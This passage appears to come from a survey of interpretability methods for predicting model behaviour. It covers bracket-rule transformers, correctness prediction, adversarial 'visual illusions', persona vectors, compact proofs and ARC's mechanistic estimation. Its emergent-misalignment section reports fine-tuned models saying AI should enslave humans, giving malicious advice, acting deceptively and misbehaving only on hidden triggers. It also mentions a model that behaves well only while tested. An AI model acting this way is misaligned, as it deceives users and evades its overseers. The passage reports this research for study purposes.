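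Another 18 models followed a rule the researchers had not planned for, labelling a new string true if it began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. This rule would get only about 75% of familiar strings right, so the models must have used something better on those and this rule only on new strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished model suppresses it on familiar inputs. More tests on familiar strings would not have revealed it.

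### What the attention patterns predict

Using only familiar strings, Li and colleagues looked at how each attention head divided its weight among the tokens when the model was about to give its answer. They looked for heads that separated "violations", the positions where closing brackets up to that point outnumber opening ones, from all other positions. In "())(", the only violation is the third symbol. They called a head hierarchical if it made this separation on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

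They predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head did label most of the new strings by the nesting rule. The prediction missed about a third of the models that did so, because some followed the rule without any head of this kind. (None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.)

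A forecaster could also have used the training settings. When Li and colleagues fitted predictors on 150 models and tested them on the other 120, the settings alone gave an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the hierarchical heads. Examining the internals was therefore unnecessary for models trained in familiar ways. But when the test models had a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen, the AUROC for the settings fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing, while the heads still gave 0.73. This second test is more relevant to a new product, because its developers have usually changed something about the training.

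### Removing the pattern

If a model uses a hierarchical head to apply the nesting rule, removing that head's influence should make the model worse at nesting. To test this, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the preceding tokens.

The ablation's effect depended on the kind of head. As expected, it lowered nesting accuracy on new strings in models with violation-detecting heads, which always give violations more weight. But it raised nesting accuracy in models with the much more common sign-matching heads, which switch depending on whether the final symbol is itself a violation. The presence of sign-matching heads predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the heads made it follow the rule less well.

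The more fire engines there are at a fire, the worse the damage will probably be, but sending them away would make it worse. Someone can therefore forecast the damage well by counting fire engines, even with no idea, or the wrong idea, of what they do. Similarly, the claim that a model applies the nesting rule using its sign-matching head supports a correct forecast about new strings but is false about the mechanism. Predictive value and causal faithfulness are separate properties that need separate tests.

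The separation is less dramatic than it first seems, because Li and colleagues classified heads for this comparison by what they did on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings behaved differently on new ones. A forecaster would have only the familiar strings, and when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on those, ablation tended to lower nesting accuracy for both kinds of head. The backwards effect is real, but it occurs in a group of heads that nobody could have identified without the new strings.

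In the same experiment, the effect of ablation on familiar inputs was a poor guide to its effect on new ones. Evening out the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed accuracy on new strings a great deal. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may have backup circuits that compensate on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. If so, a component whose removal changes nothing on the tested inputs may still matter on others.

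In a second experiment, the researchers used 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model gets the right answer whether it moves the first auxiliary verb or the main auxiliary verb to the front. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", only moving the main one gives a proper question. Heads that concentrated on the main verb in familiar sentences again predicted which models would handle new sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76. Removing those heads had almost no effect on either familiar or new sentences. So the backwards effect isn't general, and Li and colleagues claim only to have shown that it can happen.

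They also acknowledge how much it helped to know both candidate rules beforehand and to have hundreds of models to compare. A hospital has only one model, and nobody has a list of the rules it might be following.

### Predicting which answers are correct

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether each answer from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct when the prompts changed in ways that should not matter.

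They used five tasks:

- Indirect Object Identification (IOI) asks for the right name in a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to".
- PriceTag asks whether a price lies between two others.
- RAVEL tests recall of facts about named things.
- MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.
- UnlearnHP tests whether the model follows an instruction to hold back what it knows about Harry Potter.

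Researchers already had a good account of how the model does the first two tasks and a partial account of how it does the others. Huang and colleagues made two altered versions of each task, for example by writing prices in another currency, adding spelling mistakes or translating the names in the IOI sentences. These changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

Their first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the intermediate results that a correct answer requires. In PriceTag, these are whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers knew from earlier work with interchange interventions where the model stores these results when it answers correctly.

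Suppose the new prompt asks whether an item at 7 lira costs between 5 and 8 lira. A forecaster copies the activations that should mean "above the lower limit" into a run that the model is known to handle correctly, say an item at $3 with limits of $4 and $9. The model normally answers no, because 3 is below 4. If the copied activations do mean "above the lower limit", the answer should switch to yes, since 3 is also below 9. The forecaster repeats this with k different runs of this kind. The score is the share of runs whose answers match what the algorithm implies, in effect an interchange intervention accuracy for one new prompt. If it is 0.9, the model has probably computed that step properly. A score of 0.4 suggests that the change of currency has disrupted the step, so the model's answer to the lira question is more likely to be wrong.

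The second method, value probing, is cheaper. The researchers train a simple classifier on familiar prompts to read the intermediate result from the same activations. For a new prompt, the score is the probability that the classifier gives to the likeliest value:

score = maxᵢ P(value i | activations)

If the classifier assigns 97% probability to "above", the activations look like those in ordinary successful runs. If it assigns 55% to "above" and 45% to "below", the model may not have computed a definite answer. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which is useful when errors are rare or hard to find.

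Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two older approaches. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. The other trains a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones using whatever activations are convenient, such as those at the last token of the prompt. Half the answers in each test set were right and half were wrong, and the scores are AUROCs.

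On familiar PriceTag prompts, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.955, but this fell to 0.627 when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. On IOI sentences with names in another language, counterfactual simulation reached 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence and 0.607 for the last-token probe. It was the best method in eight of the ten changed versions and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

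Value probing was usually worse than counterfactual simulation and sometimes worse than the older methods. On the familiar MMLU questions, the model's own confidence was slightly better than counterfactual simulation, probably because questions on law and algebra have little in common except their multiple-choice format. On UnlearnHP with longer inputs, confidence in the answer tokens scored higher, 0.931 to 0.860.

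A causal role was also not enough by itself for reliable prediction. An ordinary right-or-wrong probe trained on the causal activations in PriceTag had its score fall from 0.955 to 0.693 after the change of currency. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but hardly predicted correctness, because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer will be right. For example, a model that misjudges two drugs has probably still recognised their names, so this recognition contributes to both right and wrong answers.

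### How both results can be true

Li and colleagues found that a feature with the wrong causal effect can predict well, while Huang and colleagues found that features with the right causal role predict best. These findings are compatible because the two groups were predicting different things.

Li and colleagues compared many models and predicted each one's rule. Anything that tends to develop in training alongside the nesting rule is useful for this, even a side effect that gets in the way. Huang and colleagues compared many answers from one model. Predicting its errors requires something that changes when the model goes wrong on a particular input, so a step that the answer depends on is a natural place to look. A side effect might look the same whether the model is right or wrong.

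Neither group showed that the other's kind of evidence is useless. Violation-detecting heads both predict the nesting rule and help carry it out. In one changed version of RAVEL, a probe on activations outside the known mechanism scored 0.837, below counterfactual simulation's 0.931 but far better than guessing.

Causal features are preferable because they give some indication of when a forecast will stop working. The number of fire engines at a fire predicts the damage only while fire brigades send more engines to bigger fires. If dispatchers change that policy, the forecast fails without warning. A forecast based on a step in the model's computation should remain good as long as the model still uses that step, which counterfactual simulation can check.

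The methods also make their predictions at different times. Li and colleagues predicted a model's behaviour before seeing any new inputs. Huang and colleagues need the new input, because they read the activations it produces. The hospital could use a method like theirs to flag doubtful answers for a pharmacist as they appear, but not to predict beforehand which kinds of question the model will get wrong. Counterfactual simulation also needs k extra runs for every answer.

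### When nobody knows the algorithm

For many important tasks, researchers have no known algorithm to check a model against. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition on one such task, olympiad mathematics. Two models can solve the same problem, one by sound reasoning and the other by a shortcut that works only for the numbers in that problem. The final answer doesn't show which method a model used, just as a perfect score on familiar brackets didn't.

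Contestants will receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether it would also solve altered versions, such as the same triangle problem with different side lengths. They may use the model's internals. The organisers can generate as many versions as they need, because mathematicians have written each solution as a short program that works for other numbers.

The organisers tried two simple methods on an open model with 8 billion weights. A probe on the activations at the end of the problem was right 58.37% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reported uncertainty is 7.5 points, so this is very weak evidence that the probe beats guessing. A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69.23%, plus or minus 10 points. These results are only baselines for contestants to beat, but they are far below Huang and colleagues' results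 on PriceTag and IOI, where the steps were known.

### Inputs designed from the mechanism

Understanding a mechanism can also help researchers predict specific inputs that should make the model fail. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Many documents start a new line after a fixed number of characters. To continue such a document, a model has to predict where the line breaks will come, although its input is tokens rather than an image of the page. In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last one is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which with a space would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model has to start a new line. In a matching prompt about element 50, "tin" brings the line to 46 characters and fits.

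Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the number of characters in the current line and the usual line width, each as a position along a curve in the space of activations. The current line's curve lies almost entirely within six dimensions, and ten features cover it, each responding to a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Attention heads then rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate of the space left, which the model compares with the length of the next word.

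Interventions supported this account. Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the model's errors when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the activations for 42 characters with those for another count changed the model's prediction about whether the line would break.

Next they used the account to make the model miscount by changing its input text rather than its activations. By examining what the attention heads respond to, they found character sequences that the heads attend to and that disrupt the count. They call these "visual illusions", by analogy with pictures that deceive the eye. Someone who had only tested the model on normal documents would have had no reason to try such sequences.

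This is the kind of forecast the hospital would most like to have, a list of new questions the model is likely to get wrong. But it covers only possible failures. An illusion shows that the counting can go wrong and why, but we can't learn from the mechanism how often such characters will appear in real documents.

It would be hard to repeat this for drug interactions. A character count is a single number that the researchers knew how to measure. They say the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is difficult for more complex concepts. Their first attempt, with probes and patching alone, made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* later found similar position features, but the automatically written labels often failed to describe what those features do in counting. Someone who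 relied on the labels would probably not have thought of the illusions.

### A surprise from fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They need to predict how this will change its behaviour on other kinds of input. In 2025, one such change surprised researchers.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. In a talk, the researchers called this "a coincidental discovery".

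*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, Nature, 2026) gives a longer account. The training set had 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with flawed code and no comment. On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, ones that conflict with what its developers intend, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

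The control experiments show why the effect was hard to foresee. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance for teaching. Someone who inspected only the code in the two insecure data sets would have predicted the same result for both. Betley and colleagues suspect that the result depends on the intention the assistant's answers seem to show.

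The misbehaviour was also easy to miss. Some models looked normal on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers when asked to write them as Python code, which resembled their training data. Others misbehaved only if the user's message contained a particular word. Models also became similarly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or lists of numbers that a model had produced when told to be evil. Betley and colleagues call for a science that can predict when such training will go wrong.

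### Directions for character traits

If so many kinds of data have a similar effect, they may be pushing the model's activations in a similar direction. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find such directions. Someone supplies the name and definition of a trait, such as sycophancy, and the rest is automatic. The method generates replies that show the trait and replies that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

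v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

*Persona vectors* focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). To test whether a direction causes its trait, the researchers added it to the model's activations while the model wrote. They report that the model's replies then showed that trait.

The same directions can serve as a forecast of what a set of training data will do. Before any training, a developer measures how far the answers in the data lie along v, compared with the answers the model would have given itself:

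shift = average of (a_data − a_own) · v

Here a_data is the activation for an answer in the training data, and a_own is the activation for the model's own answer to the same question. Suppose the hospital wants to fine-tune its model on pharmacists' old replies. If these average 3.1 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own replies average 1.2, the shift is 1.9, and fine-tuning will probably make the model more likely to agree with whoever is asking. If another set of replies has a shift of 0.1, there is less reason to worry about that trait. According to the paper's abstract, the researchers used their vectors to predict and control such changes in personality. Predicting these changes is better than discovering them by accident, because a developer can discard the data before it does harm.

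The hospital can use shifts like this 1.9 to rank sets of training data by how strongly they should affect the model. The shift is not an error rate, though, so someone still has to measure how a given shift changes the model's answers. The hospital also has to choose which trait to measure in advance. Nobody predicted the effect of insecure code from a model's internals, and a developer who had measured only politeness and humour would have had no warning of it. The directions became useful for predicting such effects after an accidental discovery had shown which traits to measure.

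Later experiments suggest that no single trait accounts for all of the misbehaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the model along an honesty direction found before the fine-tuning. It is encouraging that this direction still worked afterwards. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above where it had started, but they reduced the rate of misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%, a cut of less than half in the first case and about half in the second.

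Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer to each question would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training and test prompts in directions with moderate to high overlap, which may help explain how training on one subject affects answers on another. The study covered known questions in models with a known problem, so a developer can't yet use this method to rule out other kinds of unexpected behaviour.

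### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation should count as an evaluation of a model only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require falsifiability. An interpretation is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism again in other runs and on other data, and predictive if it implies what should happen under conditions that nobody has tried yet.

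They rate four families of methods against these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models have to base their answers on concepts that experts have labelled in advance, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. None of the four families meets all three standards.

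The ratings in the row for attention patterns seem too harsh, because in the bracket experiment attention on familiar strings did predict behaviour on new ones. Lee and colleagues' low opinion of attention pictures is understandable, since a picture of a head's attention weights predicts nothing by itself. But Li and colleagues turned the picture into a testable claim by fixing an 80% threshold and applying the resulting rule to new strings. The ratings therefore depend partly on how researchers use a method.

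In Lee and colleagues' example, a translation model might confuse being a doctor with being male. Even if nobody had noticed this, researchers who found that the model's features for profession and gender overlapped could predict errors on sentences about female doctors, then test the model on such sentences. For a fair test, Lee and colleagues want researchers to commit to one measure of overlap beforehand, because several measures can fit the same failure once it is known. Emergent misalignment raises the same problem, since a model's activations contain thousands of possible directions and it is easy to find one that fits past misbehaviour. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers fixed a direction in advance and used it to forecast the effects of new data sets, including ones that turn out to be harmless.

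## Calculating output statistics from the weights

Researchers could commit in advance to judging every explanation of a network by how well it yields a numerical estimate of the network's performance. An explanation that gave no estimate, or a poor one, would fail however convincing it sounded. Some researchers want the estimate to come with a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts an unproved estimate, provided that it is calculated from the network's weights and structure instead of a sample of its outputs.

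### Explanations that prove a minimum accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no neurons, and on average they got 99.92% of sequences right.

The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, nearly all the attention goes to 40, so the network outputs 40. Gross and colleagues used this account to construct proofs of the form

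b ≤ accuracy over all possible sequences

A program calculates b from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that b cannot exceed the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

Running the model on all 64⁴ sequences (about 16.8 million) proves its exact accuracy without any knowledge of the mechanism. This takes around 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion). The researchers could feasibly do this only for sequences of up to four numbers.

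A shorter proof uses the network's structure. To show that the network is right about 12, 40, 7, 25, the proof can check simpler sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and one other, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25. The head takes a weighted average of its inputs, so a mixture of 12 and 7 can't cause an error that neither causes alone. This reduces the number of cases from 64⁴ to a small multiple of 64³.

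The shortest proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. Numbers well below the largest get so little attention that the program can use a single worst-case bound for all of them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
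| Use the full account of attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column measures how much the explanation leaves unexplained. Without an explanation, a full description of the network's behaviour needs 64 scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion numbers. The full explanation reduces this to about 8,000. Among the 102 kinds of proof that Gross and colleagues tried, those that used more understanding tended to be shorter.

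The guarantee also becomes weaker as the proofs get shorter, because the account of the mechanism is not perfectly accurate. The head's attention depends slightly on things other than size, and a proof that ignores them has to allow for their worst possible effect. Proofs of the same length usually gave stronger guarantees for networks where the simplified account of attention was more accurate. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this accuracy accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee. A proof can therefore measure how faithful an explanation is, as intervention tests also try to do, but it covers every possible input instead of a selection.

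### Small errors that add up

The method has trouble with what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, the small errors that remain because no explanation covers them. A proof has to assume that they combine in the worst way. Suppose a calculation has ten steps, and each may be off by 10% in either direction. If every error pushes the result upwards, it is 159% too high, since 1.1¹⁰ is about 2.59. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the result is typically off by about 30%.

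In a one-layer network, one of the attention head's matrices is the product of several smaller ones. When Gross and colleagues simplified the whole product, the error was small. When they simplified each smaller matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why such errors cancel, which would prevent a proof from using the cancellation.

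*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has since taken a different approach to provable guarantees, finding circuits automatically and proving things about them. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens. ARC, which had funded their project, was already working on such arguments.

### Deducing a rate instead of sampling it

A mechanistic estimate is an estimate of an output characteristic, deduced from a model's weights and structure. The deduction may assume that two quantities are independent when nobody has found a reason for them to be related, so the estimate is not a proof. In the ten-step example, the deduction could assume that the errors mostly cancel.

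The advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events, as an example in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows. Suppose that a program labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If someone who understands the model can tell that the conditions are independent, then

P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Testers would need about 10¹⁸ random runs to see one catastrophe. Estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately takes about three million runs in total, though the result will be rough because each condition turns up only about once in a million runs.

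This calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. If one hidden cause could trigger all three, the answer would be far too low. Butler and Finelli warned that no feasible amount of testing could establish that several versions of a program fail independently. ARC proposes using the model's structure to show that the conditions are independent, for instance by finding that they depend on unrelated parts of the input.

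ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. Suppose a network outputs 0 or some other number for each of the 2²⁰ possible strings of 20 bits, and a crude analysis of its structure suggests an average of 0. Someone runs 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be

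100 / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0001

because it counts the 100 outputs that are now known and keeps the original guess for the other million or so. This looks perverse, and if the network always outputs 1, it is badly wrong. ARC's answer is that there must then be a reason in the structure why the output is always 1, and the estimator needs to have that reason before it may conclude anything about the other inputs.

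The rule makes more sense for a model that might behave well only when tested, such as Hilton's imagined model that changes in 2032, because the answers testers have seen may not be representative.

### The matching sampling principle

Random sampling is hard to beat because it works on any program, however complicated. ARC conjectures that, given a good enough explanation of the program, a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

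The statement involves a network M with weights θ, an explanation π, and an estimator G, which is an algorithm that reads both. The network's input has two parts, a context c and the rest, x. For each c, the estimator has to say what M outputs on average over all x. The principle claims that every architecture has an estimator G, and every set of weights θ has an explanation π not much longer than θ itself, such that for any tolerance ε:

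time(G) ≤ constant × time(M) / ε²

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − meanₓ M(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of varianceₓ M(c, x)

and G is mechanistic. The right-hand sides describe sampling. Running M on 1/ε² random inputs takes 1/ε² times as long as running it once, and the average of the outputs has an expected squared error of ε² times their variance. If the hospital's model gives dangerous answers 2% of the time and ε is 0.01, sampling means 10,000 runs and a typical error of 0.14 percentage points. The mechanistic estimate must be at least as close in about the same time.

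Without the context c, the estimator would only have to find one average, and the explanation could simply be that average, written down in advance. In the hospital example, c might be a patient's medical history and x the question about that patient. There are too many possible histories for an explanation of limited length to list a failure rate for each, so it has to contain something more general about how the model works.

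ARC believes the principle mainly because a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A crude analysis predicts an average of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, too far off to be chance. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation is that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can get the exact average by running the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those bits, which takes about a tenth of the work.

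The principle is a conjecture, and not a fully formal one, because nobody has defined "mechanistic". One surprising consequence is that a method could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two programs' strategies, without having them play. The principle implies only that a good explanation exists, which is of no use unless someone can find it. A stronger version is that for any training procedure, there is a second procedure that tracks it and builds up the explanation as training proceeds, in about the same time, so the developer would pay roughly twice as much for the model.

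Most of the evidence comes from problems with no learned structure. ARC reports a mechanistic algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating the chance that a random point lies on the correct side of many random planes. It reports others for several related mathematical problems. These successes make the principle more believable for random objects, but language models have learned structure.

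### A network with ten weights

ARC wanted trained networks small enough to explain completely, so during the debate between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability it released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these reads only two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It has two neurons, whose values h it updates after each number:

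h ← ReLU(Wh + ux)

It then multiplies h by another table of weights, the output table, to get a score for each position. W has four weights, u has two and the output table has four, ten in total.

After studying the trained network, ARC wrote a tidier one by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. If the numbers are 3 and 5, its neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number. After the second they hold

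ReLU(−3 + 5) = 2 and ReLU(3 − 5) = 0

The scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3. In general, the first score is x₁ − x₀ and the second is x₀ − x₁, so the network always gives the right answer.

The trained network does nearly the same with less tidy weights. The gap between the two scores (the second minus the first) follows a simple formula:

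Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Here a₀ and a₁ are positive, but their values depend on which ReLUs are active. Rays from the origin divide the x₀–x₁ plane into six regions, each with its own pair of values, so Δ is piecewise linear. The network is right when Δ is positive for x₀ > x₁ and negative for x₀ < x₁.

In four of the regions, it is enough to check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. That settles the sign of Δ throughout the region, and the network makes no errors there. The other two regions lie along the diagonal, where the two numbers are nearly equal. There a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer along a line very slightly tilted from the diagonal, by half of 1/2,048 of a radian, and gets the pairs between the two lines wrong. This happens at both ends of the diagonal, so the wrong answers fill a total angle of 1/2,048 out of a full turn of 2π:

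error rate ≈ (1 / 2,048) / 2π ≈ 1 / 13,000

The inputs come from a normal distribution, which makes every direction from the centre equally likely, so this share of the circle is also the share of inputs. It is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate a rate this low, while the calculation takes a few operations. The calculation also identifies the inputs that the network gets wrong, which are pairs that differ by less than about one part in 2,000.

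### Surprise accounting

An accurate estimate does not show that an explanation is complete, since it could be accurate by luck. ARC uses a second measure, called surprise accounting, which adds up the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. It counts them in bits. Correctly calling one coin toss is worth one bit, and an event with probability p is worth

log₂(1/p) bits

Someone who thought the network was guessing and then saw it get 1,000 answers right would have 1,000 bits of surprise. A good explanation replaces most of these with a few facts about the weights. For the ten-weight network, ARC's bill is as follows:

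| What ARC had to check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The accuracy itself adds almost nothing, because it follows from these facts.

Forty bits of coincidence would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring in a random network, but training does not choose weights at random. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks would account for ten bits, and gradient descent selects much more strongly. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection in its training, because training could then explain all of it. ARC says only that 40 bits "plausibly" meets this standard, because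 nobody has an exact figure for the selection.

The explanation of the ten-weight network checks the regions one by one. That would not count as understanding in a deep network, where the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The list of checks would soon contain far more bits than the weights, and going through it would take longer than sampling.

### From 32 weights to 432

The network with four neurons and a list of three numbers has 32 weights and an accuracy of 98.5%. ARC found that parts of this network are approximately mirror images of each other, so one check could replace several. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

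The next network ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers, and is 95.3% accurate. ARC has not managed to explain it fully, but it did work out what five of the neurons do. One holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. After 2, 7, 5 and 9, the first would hold about 7 and the second about 2. Other neurons compare the latest number with the largest in a list that omits one earlier number.

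These values are useful because removing a number from a list changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest becomes the new maximum. ARC used this idea to write a 22-neuron network by hand with 99% accuracy.

This would be a good result by the usual standards of interpretability. Researchers had found meaningful features, could explain how the weights compute them, and had built a working network on the same principle. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. Its descriptions of the five are also approximate, with larger errors for more complicated neurons. None of this gives an estimate of the 95.3% figure, let alone identifies which inputs make up the other 4.7%.

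ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. Volunteers have since described more of the neurons, and one volunteer found a simple formula that closely fits the activations of four neurons. These descriptions still rely partly on observed activations, so they are not yet estimates deduced from the weights. As of June 2026, ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which the estimator has to use structure, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal essay by one of its researchers.

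Cammarata estimates from his audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. That model has tens of millions of times as many weights as ARC's. Even in ARC's model, knowing the main jobs of five of the 16 neurons did not give an error rate, and knowing all 16 might not have either, because the errors come from the places where the descriptions are slightly off.

### Wide networks with random weights

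ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have layers of neurons but no attention. The weights are random, as they are before training, and so are the inputs. The task is to calculate a particular network's average output from its weights without running it.

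For a single neuron this is easy. Suppose it multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results, and each input comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum also has a normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The average after a ReLU is then

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

A sampling estimate from 100 inputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

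The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer have a normal distribution (a ReLU never outputs a negative number), and neurons that share inputs tend to rise and fall together. Wu and colleagues track this with cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means. Second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, which measure how much each neuron varies and how much pairs of neurons vary together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and three-way relationships. In a normal distribution, every cumulant above order two is zero, so the higher ones measure how far the activations depart from normal.

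The method, cumulant propagation, begins with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly. At each weight matrix, it calculates the new cumulants from the old ones by multiplication. At each layer of ReLUs, it replaces the ReLU with a sum of polynomials that fits well where the neuron's values usually fall, and approximates the resulting cumulants. It repeats these steps through the last layer, then reads off the mean of the output. The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to keep, and a higher K takes more computation.

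The approximation improves as the layer's width n, its number of neurons, increases. Each neuron in a wide layer adds up many small contributions, and such sums are close to normally distributed, so the cumulants that the method drops are small. Wu and colleagues found that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. To achieve this, they had to correct for the fact that the covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider but the variance of one neuron does not. Without these corrections, the error stopped shrinking with width.

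To reach a squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to

n² / ε²

since one run of the network takes about n² multiplications. For the best version of cumulant propagation, Wu and colleagues proved a time proportional to

n / ε²

which is better by a factor of n. The proof holds for a fixed number of layers, for a small enough ε, and for polynomials in place of ReLUs. It also leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't show how wide a network must be before the method wins.

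In experiments at width 256 with ordinary ReLUs, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for those with four. With eight hidden layers and K = 4, they did worse than sampling. Errors also build up with depth in the experiments, though much less severely than in the proofs. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep networks or in narrow ones.

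These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it.

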